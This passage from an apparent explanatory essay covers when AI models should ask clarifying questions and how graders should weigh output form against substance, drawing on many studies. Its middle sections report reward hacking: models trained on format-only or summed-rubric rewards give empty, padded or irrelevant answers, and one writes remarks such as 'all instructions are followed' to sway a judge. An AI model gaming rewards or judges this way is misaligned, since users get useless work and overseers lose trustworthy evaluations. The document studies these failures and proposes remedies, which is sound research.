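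Agents almost never asked for clarification unless the prompt mentioned asking. When told it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the shortened reports. When told that asking was critical to success, it failed to ask on 18%, and it asked needlessly on only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. When encouraged to ask, Llama 3.1 70B did so on nearly every report, whether or not anything was missing.

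Newer models still had trouble when they had to ask for missing information in Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026). Each task had three to five gaps, and an agent had to resolve all of them to pass. Given all the information, four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for what was missing, they solved 5% to 39%. On coding tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

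These drops are so large partly because missing one gap fails the whole task. Many of the gaps were also hidden until the agent started work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it saw just the task description. A mismatch like the one in case E should be easier to notice, because the PDF and the editing are mentioned in the same sentence.

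### Does asking improve the result?

Asking helps a great deal in software tasks. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client before it started coding. The table shows the share of tasks in which the finished software passed every test.

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | All requirements given |
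|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The agents had instructions in their prompt to ask about delivery details, including how the client would run the software and what output it should produce. These details are closely related to artifact type, but the experiment can't show whether the agents would have asked about them on their own.

An agent can sometimes find the answer without asking. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of users' first instructions left out something the task required. An agent could have used the project to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. In case E, a folder of earlier budgets, all in Excel, would be good evidence that the user wants a spreadsheet. If it raised the probability of that from 0.7 to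 0.95, the expected loss from substituting one would be only 1, and the assistant wouldn't have had to interrupt the user.

Liu and colleagues also tested agents on 64 tasks with incomplete instructions. Eight leading models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first submission when prompted to treat the instruction as evidence than when prompted to follow it literally. But inference can go wrong too. In 25 of 100 failed attempts the researchers examined, the main problem was that the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own.

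Assistants should ask questions about the deliverable early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld a detail from an agent, then supplied it at different points in its work (e.g. "the target format is CSV, not JSON"). On one benchmark, when the missing detail concerned what to deliver, the success rate was 0.78 if the agent learned it 10% of the way through, 0.50 at 30% and 0.39 at 70%. The last rate was about the same as when the agent never learned the detail (0.40). The samples were small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent that has already designed slides can't easily turn them into a spreadsheet.

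When the agents could decide for themselves, they tended to ask late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models date from 2025.

### How many questions will people answer?

Most of these experiments can't settle this, because simulated users don't get bored. They do show that agents ask many questions of little use. In Li and colleagues' *FDE-Bench*, 60% to 69% of the questions to the simulated customer didn't match any missing requirement. On the five cases with the most requirements, all eight systems asked more questions when asking was compulsory, but only five of the systems produced better work, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

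Asking fewer questions can work about as well. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask only about details that matter to the task and that a user could plausibly know. A coding agent solved 36.8% of shortened bug reports with this model asking the questions, about the same as with GPT-5, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Some benchmarks now account for the burden on users. *ClarEval* (2026) penalizes redundant questions, and *CONTRA* (2026) compares ways of choosing questions when an agent can ask at most five.

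In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), 76 people tried to get an image generator to reproduce a reference picture, and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. An assistant trained to ask about the missing details that mattered most produced closer matches than the untrained version, with fewer questions and in less time. The study doesn't establish a general limit on people's patience, and someone describing a picture may be more patient than someone who wants a budget by noon.

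Asking can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an AI assistant. The assistant asked half of them two questions before answering. These participants felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke a requirement in the instructions. They were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about.

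A user who has answered "PDF or spreadsheet?" might therefore trust the file too much. The assistant can still ask, but it should point out anything in the file that needs checking.

### How products make the choice

OpenAI faced a simple version of this problem in October 2024, when it launched canvas, an editing window that ChatGPT could open beside the chat. According to *Introducing canvas* (2024), OpenAI trained the model to open the window for requests like a blog post on the history of coffee beans, but not for general questions like help with a dinner recipe. For writing, OpenAI prioritized opening the window whenever it would help, even if it sometimes opened unnecessarily. For coding, it made the model more reluctant, to avoid disrupting experienced users, who it evidently thought would be bothered more by an unnecessary window.

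Canvas mainly changed where the text appeared. Assistants can now also make finished files and edit a user's code, so a wrong guess can do more damage.

Anthropic's 2025 guide to prompting its Claude 4 models covered the choice in case D. It warned that a user who asks Claude to "suggest some changes" may get only suggestions, even if they wanted Claude to make the changes. The guide also gave developers two standing instructions for setting the default in a particular product. One tells Claude to make changes by default and infer what the user probably wants, while the other tells it to stick to information and recommendations until the user clearly asks for changes.

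Some coding tools also make it easier for the assistant to ask. Trinh and colleagues note that Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and that Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's research on how people supervise agents. New users tended to approve each step, while experienced users let Claude work and stepped in when something went wrong. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. A user in case D who approves each step could reject an unwanted edit before it happened, but one who no longer reviews every step would see it only afterwards.

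OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which predates the October revision of the rules, describes guidance on limiting side effects by favoring reversible approaches and avoiding bad surprises, balanced against finishing the task quickly. The table of costs above is based on broadly the same reasoning.

### Burdening users or overriding them

Every question interrupts the user. Someone who requests a budget in the evening and finds only a question the next morning has lost a night over a choice that might have taken a minute to reverse. If the delay raises the penalty for asking from 3 to 8, asking becomes the worst of the four options in case E. Some graders also discourage questions. *DUET*'s spreadsheet grader, for example, fails an agent for asking when the request is clear.

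But a guess takes the decision away from the user, who may have a reason for wanting a particular format that they didn't mention. For example, an auditor might accept only PDFs. If the assistant doesn't disclose the guess, the user may not realize there was a decision to make.

Whether an assistant should guess or ask depends largely on whether the user will notice the guess and can easily undo it. If so, the assistant should usually make its best guess and say what it did. If not, it should ask, or do only the part that is safe while it waits for an answer. The choice is harder when a mistake would affect other people. For example, a spreadsheet is hard to replace once six colleagues have entered their figures in it.

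### The five cases

In case A, the assistant should make the spreadsheet, because the file is useful even if the user meant "spreadsheet" loosely. Adding a short table to the reply does no harm. If the harness can't save files, the assistant should provide the table and say why there is no file.

In case B, the agent should write the script, show which names would change and offer to run it. Renaming the files immediately would be reasonable only if the user had made clear that they wanted that, and even then the agent should keep a record of the old names.

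In case C, it should return bare JSON, with no fence and no note.

Case D remains arguable. The assistant should usually explain the fix and offer to apply it. If the coding tool can restore the earlier version, the assistant could also reasonably make the edit and explain it, especially if the user has welcomed such edits before. Some programmers would still object to having to review a change when they had asked a question.

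Case E is arguable too, though sending both files is a safe choice. The assistant should say that the spreadsheet is the one to edit, since the PDF will be out of date as soon as someone changes a figure. A PDF with fillable fields would fit the wording and allow some editing, but colleagues could change only the fields the assistant had set up.

The assistant could also reasonably send only the spreadsheet, with a note. The user can export it as a PDF in seconds, while turning a PDF back into a spreadsheet loses the formulas. If that lowers the penalty for a wrong substitution from 20 to 5, the expected penalty for substituting is 1.5, slightly better than for sending both. But if the PDF has to go straight to an auditor, even a penalty of 20 may be too low.

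## Four scoring rules applied to the same outputs

A grader that has judged an output's substance and its form still has to decide how much each should count. Suppose it gives the output a substance score $s$ between 0 and 1, and a form score $f$ of 1 for the right artifact type or 0 for the wrong one. It could then use any of these rules:

- A gate gives zero to any output of the wrong type, so the score is $sf$.
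- A weighted sum adds the two scores as $ws + (1-w)f$, where $w$ is the weight on substance.
- Two separate scores report $s$ and $f$ side by side.
- Value after conversion loss is $s(1 - k(1-f))$, where $k$ is the share of the output's value that the recipient loses because it came in the wrong type.

In the last rule, an output of the right type scores $s$ and an output of the wrong type scores $s(1-k)$. If $k$ is 1, the formula becomes $sf$, which is the gate, so every output of the wrong type is treated as worthless. If $k$ is 0, it becomes $s$ and form doesn't matter.

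The weighted sum is the only one of these formulas that gives credit for an empty file. A blank spreadsheet has no substance but is the right type, so with $w = 0.8$ it scores 0.2. The gate and the conversion-loss rule both give it zero.

Many graders mix these rules. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, calculates a weighted rubric score but replaces it with zero if the agent fails any mandatory requirement. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* is slightly more lenient. An output scores zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, but keeps its score if it only partly meets one.

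### Two models, two rankings

This illustration uses invented numbers and assumes that form and substance are independent. Model X averages 0.9 on substance and chooses the right form half the time. Model Y averages 0.7 on substance and chooses the right form 95% of the time.

| Rule | Model X | Model Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.45 | 0.665 | Y |
| Weighted sum, 0.8 on substance | 0.82 | 0.75 | X |
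| Two separate scores | 0.9 and 50% | 0.7 and 95% | none |
| Conversion loss, $k = 0.2$ | 0.81 | 0.693 | X |
| Conversion loss, $k = 0.8$ | 0.54 | 0.672 | Y |

Under the conversion-loss rule, X scores $0.9 - 0.45k$ and Y scores $0.7 - 0.035k$, so X scores higher only when $k$ is below about 0.48. X is therefore the better choice for someone who can paste a table into Excel in a minute, and Y is better for someone who feeds the output to a strict program overnight.

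The winner under the weighted sum also changes when the weight on substance falls below about 0.69. But the right weight is hard to determine, whereas $k$ describes something that happens to the recipient, which a researcher could measure.

A criterion's weight can also misrepresent how much it affects the score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a model judge may separate good from bad outputs more sharply on one criterion than on another. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 when a file is present and 0.05 when it is missing, but gives 0.7 for correct totals and 0.4 for wrong ones. With equal weights, a missing file then lowers the score three times as much as wrong totals do.

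Form and substance may be correlated in practice, because a model may get both wrong on hard tasks. If X averaged 1.0 on substance when its form was right and 0.8 when it was wrong, its score under the gate would be 0.5 instead of 0.45. Its weighted sum would still be 0.82, because that depends only on the averages. A benchmark that uses a gate or conversion loss should therefore score each output before averaging.

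### Rewarding form alone

The choice of scoring rule affects what a model learns to do in training. The clearest danger is empty compliance, where an output meets every format requirement but doesn't do the job. For example, Yao and colleagues' chemistry model wrote valid but irrelevant code.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) gives a more extreme example. A prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, and also required certain keywords, at least 972 words and some highlighted text. A model trained only on requirements like these repeated the keywords in bold over and over without mentioning the flowers.

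This kind of training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFBench, a test of output requirements that a program can check, from 25.5 to 44.6. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The researchers then tried adding a reward model, so that an output that met at least some requirements gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost 0.5 if not. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30.

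*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in five small models. Rewarding the models only for meeting the requirements raised average compliance on IFBench from 26.98 to 44.93, but a model judge's rating of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. In one model, the average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

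Their remedy doesn't need a judge during training. Before training, the original model answers each request twice, once with the formatting requirements and once without. The researchers calculate how likely the original model would be to write each answer to the plain request, and these two likelihoods set a lower and an upper limit. During training, an answer that meets at least one requirement earns a small bonus if its likelihood falls between the limits. An answer above the upper limit earns nothing, because very predictable text is often just repetition. Average compliance rose to 34.64 and quality stayed at 4.59. Compliance rose less than half as much as before, but the models still answered the question.

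Large models, too, can meet a requirement without giving a useful answer. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question it could answer well, and required the answer to include exactly five numbers. The model met the requirement by replying "No. 0 1 2 3 4."

### Adding up a rubric

A weighted sum that includes substance should prevent the worst of this, but a model can still offset a serious failure by collecting easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this on medical questions by keeping the criteria the same and changing only how the reward combined them. The researchers measured how many points of a detailed rubric each answer covered, and whether the answer was appropriate according to criteria that doctors wrote and that were not used in training. A model judge applied both the rubric and the doctors' criteria.

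| Reward used to train Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Each criterion scored separately, then summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, all-or-nothing | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

The model trained on the sum answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text. Length wasn't the main cause, since a version trained to write 42% less scored only 27.1 on appropriateness.

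The researchers could see the problem before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and checking how the reward changed. Naming an extra item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

A spreadsheet rubric could fail in the same way. If it gives one point each for a title, currency symbols, coloured headers and correct totals, a model can earn three of the four points without calculating any totals.

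These results are stronger evidence against summing small criteria than for strict gates, because groups with partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing groups. All five trained models in the table scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained one. On writing tasks, however, summing raised appropriateness by 16 points.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in medicine and science. Strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The paper attributes this to what the rubrics left out. Both explanations may be partly right.

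### Gates and separate scores

The best direct evidence for a gate comes from *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. Rewarding the model only when an output met every criterion raised its score from 51.4 to 58.1. Rewarding it for the share of criteria met raised the score to 53.6. The paper reports 55.7 for an equal mix of the two rewards, but the three category scores it lists for that mix average 52.8. The test also counts only outputs that meet every criterion, so it favors a model trained on the same rule. In one of the three categories, the fractional reward still beat the all-or-nothing reward by 8 points.

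A gate can fail in training if the model almost never produces the right type. The usual method has the model write several answers to each request and compares their rewards, but this gives no training signal when every answer scores zero. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) reports training a small search agent whose accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9% under a summed reward, while its reward rose. Rewarding good search habits only when the answer was at least partly correct stopped this, but Verma warns that such a gate fails if almost no answers are correct. These were small runs by one practitioner.

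The opposite problem occurs when every answer passes. *PAPO* (2026) multiplied a correctness score by a rubric score, which kept training from collapsing. But once all the answers to a question were correct and had similar rubric scores, the model had little left to learn from. *PAPO* therefore compares rubric scores separately, among only the correct answers.

Keeping separate scores can help with form too. Suppose a model writes two answers, and one is useless and in the wrong form. Under the usual method, the other answer's advantage is its total reward minus the average of the two totals, divided by their standard deviation. If that answer is a correct chat table, the totals are 0 and 1, and its advantage is 0.71. If it is a correct spreadsheet, the totals are 0 and 2, but its advantage is still 0.71, so training reinforces making the file no more strongly than writing the table in chat.

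Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, calculate the advantage for each reward separately, then add the results. The table still gets 0.71, but the spreadsheet gets 1.41. They tested this on tool calls, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 30.18% with the usual method to 32.81%, and the share of outputs in the correct format rose from 76.33% to 80.66%. The gains were smaller in a 3-billion-parameter model. Verma also tried the method and counts it among the ideas that failed.

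The *GDPO* experiments also show the limits of adjusting reward weights. In mathematics, the model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under a length limit, which was much easier to earn. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On one competition test, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could similarly reward the right file type only when the figures in the file are correct.

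### Unrequested substitution

None of these experiments used conversion loss as a reward. Such a reward should discourage empty compliance, since a file with no substance scores zero, but it could encourage a model to ignore the requested type. Suppose a model produces a working spreadsheet in 85% of attempts and a broken one, which scores zero, in the rest. If $k$ is 0.1, a correct chat table scores 0.9 every time and a spreadsheet averages 0.85, so the model would learn to stop making spreadsheets.

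That may be the right choice for someone who wants the figures immediately. But the user asked for a spreadsheet, and a low $k$ gives the model no incentive to disclose the change. A developer could set a minimum $k$ whenever the user names a type, and remove that minimum only if the assistant discloses the substitution.

*IFDECORATOR* (2025) describes a stricter rule, which gives a reward of 1 only if the output passes every stated requirement and a model judge finds that it fulfils the intent of the instruction. This discourages both empty compliance and substitution. In case E, where the user wants a PDF that colleagues can edit, an ordinary PDF would fail on intent and a spreadsheet alone would fail on the stated format. Sending both would pass.

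### Estimating conversion loss

Of at least three ways to estimate $k$, the simplest for a person is to time the conversion and divide by the time a correct output of the right type would save. If a table saves 30 minutes of work and takes 3 minutes to paste and tidy, $k$ is 0.1. In the earlier GDPval example, converting a file took 20 minutes (an invented figure) and a professional took 404 minutes to do the job from scratch, so $k$ would be about 0.05. $k$ should be capped at 1, because a user can always throw the output away.

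Timing misses some losses. A client may reject a plain text file that would take five minutes to convert, because they expected finished work. A researcher could show some clients the right type and others the wrong type, with identical content. If $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the two acceptance rates, then

$$k = 1 - \frac{a_0}{a_1}$$

With rates of 80% and 60%, $k$ would be 0.25. This measures what clients accept, which may not match what they can use.

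For output that goes to a program, the grader can run the program. $k$ is 1 if the program stops with an error and nobody is there to fix it, and 0 if it loads the data correctly. Yao and colleagues similarly check that chemistry code compiles, but some of their programs compiled and were still irrelevant, so the grader has to score substance separately.

Users differ in how much value they lose, so a benchmark may need an average $k$. If 30% of users would lose 0.9 of the value of a chat table and the rest would lose 0.05, the average is about 0.31. That is good enough for comparing models, but it describes almost no individual user.

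### Scoring the five cases

The table below assumes the substance is perfect in every case. The gate and the weighted sum check whether the output matches the type the user asked for, as a simple file check would. The value after conversion loss depends on whether the recipient can use the output for the evident purpose. The values of $k$ are again invented.

| Output | Gate | Weighted sum | $k$ | Value after conversion loss |
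|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short table in the chat | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B: files renamed, no script | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C: fenced JSON, strict program | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| C: fenced JSON, forgiving program | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| D: code edited, explanation wanted | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| E: ordinary PDF | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| E: spreadsheet with a note | 0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| E: both files | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

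The rules disagree most on Case E. A model trained on the gate would learn to send the PDF that colleagues can't easily edit. The only way to fix this is to change what counts as the right form. In the conversion-loss formula, $f$ should be 1 when the recipient can use the output as it is, whatever the file is called.

In case A, a missing formula could lower either $s$ or $1-k$. The grader should count it only once, and should count it under substance if the user needs a budget that recalculates.

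The formula never goes below zero for any value of $k$ up to 1, which is a limitation in Case B. An agent that renames files and keeps no record of the old names may leave the user worse off than if it had done nothing. The grader should record that damage separately.

The score in case D applies only if the user wanted an explanation. If the user wanted the edit, the output should score 1. A grader who can't tell which the user wanted shouldn't assume either one.

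### Instructions for raters and model judges

Raters don't need to know any of these formulas. They need to record enough for someone else to apply whichever rule suits the job. The following instructions would do that:

1. Name the reader. Write down who or what will receive the output and what they will do with it. Copy the words in the request or context that support this. If there are none, write "unclear".
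2. Score the substance as if it had arrived in the right form. Open the file and check it, and don't rely on the assistant's description.
3. Write down the type the user asked for and the type the assistant delivered. Say whether the assistant disclosed any difference.
4. Say whether the reader could use the output as it is. If not, estimate how many minutes the conversion would take. If the reader is a program, run it.
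5. List any changes the assistant made that the user didn't ask for, and say whether the user can undo them.
6. If the request reasonably fits more than one type, flag it and list the types you would accept. Don't lower the score because the assistant chose one of them or asked which was wanted.

The second instruction has the same aim as *DUET*'s rule to judge the file, but it doesn't require a zero for substance when the file is missing.

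Separate questions matter because graders often give credit when an output meets only one of two requirements. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a judge used for training had given credit that three stronger judges all rejected. In 32.9% of them, the criterion required two things and the output had only one. A grader could easily make this mistake with "Provides a spreadsheet with correct totals." *AdvancedIF* includes a better example, a rubric for a list of hikes with one question about whether the answer recommends five to eight hikes and another about the style of the headers. A sample answer passed the first and failed the second.

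Some criteria depend on others, however. If there is no workbook, its formulas can't work. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes rubrics that ignore such links and proposes a graph of the criteria so that the reward can account for them. For artifact types, a short note such as "score this only if the file opens" would often be enough.

A program should answer the parts of questions 3 and 4 that it can check, and a model judge can answer the rest one at a time. *AdvancedIF* also found that models in training began writing things like "all instructions are followed" to influence the judge. The researchers added a criterion against such remarks, which solved the problem in their experiments.

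The flags are useful even if nobody reads the rest of the form. Zhang and colleagues found that raters often disagree on requests with more than one valid reading, so a developer could leave flagged requests out of training or accept any of the listed types.

### Does scoring by purpose reward guessing?

A rater who scores by purpose has to guess what the user wanted. Two raters may guess differently, and a model trained on their scores may learn to override plain instructions whenever it can generate a reason to. Checking for the named file type avoids these problems. The check takes little effort, graders will usually agree on it, and a user who writes "PDF" can predict what they'll get.

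This is a serious objection, and it is why raters are asked to copy the user's words that support a purpose. In case E, the rater can copy "so my team can edit the figures". If the user had asked only for "a PDF of the budget", the rater would have nothing to copy and should treat PDF as the correct type. A rater's hunch that most people prefer spreadsheets isn't evidence of what this user wants.

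Literal scoring also involves a guess, but a less visible one. A gate in case E assumes that the user cares more about getting a PDF than about the editing they mentioned. Recording the named type separately keeps the literal score available, so a developer can compare the two scores and read the outputs where they differ.

The objection is strongest where there is little evidence, as in case D. A developer could measure this by having two raters independently name the reader and the purpose before seeing any outputs. If the raters often disagree on a set of requests, purpose-based scores for those requests are mostly guesswork, and the developer shouldn't train on them.
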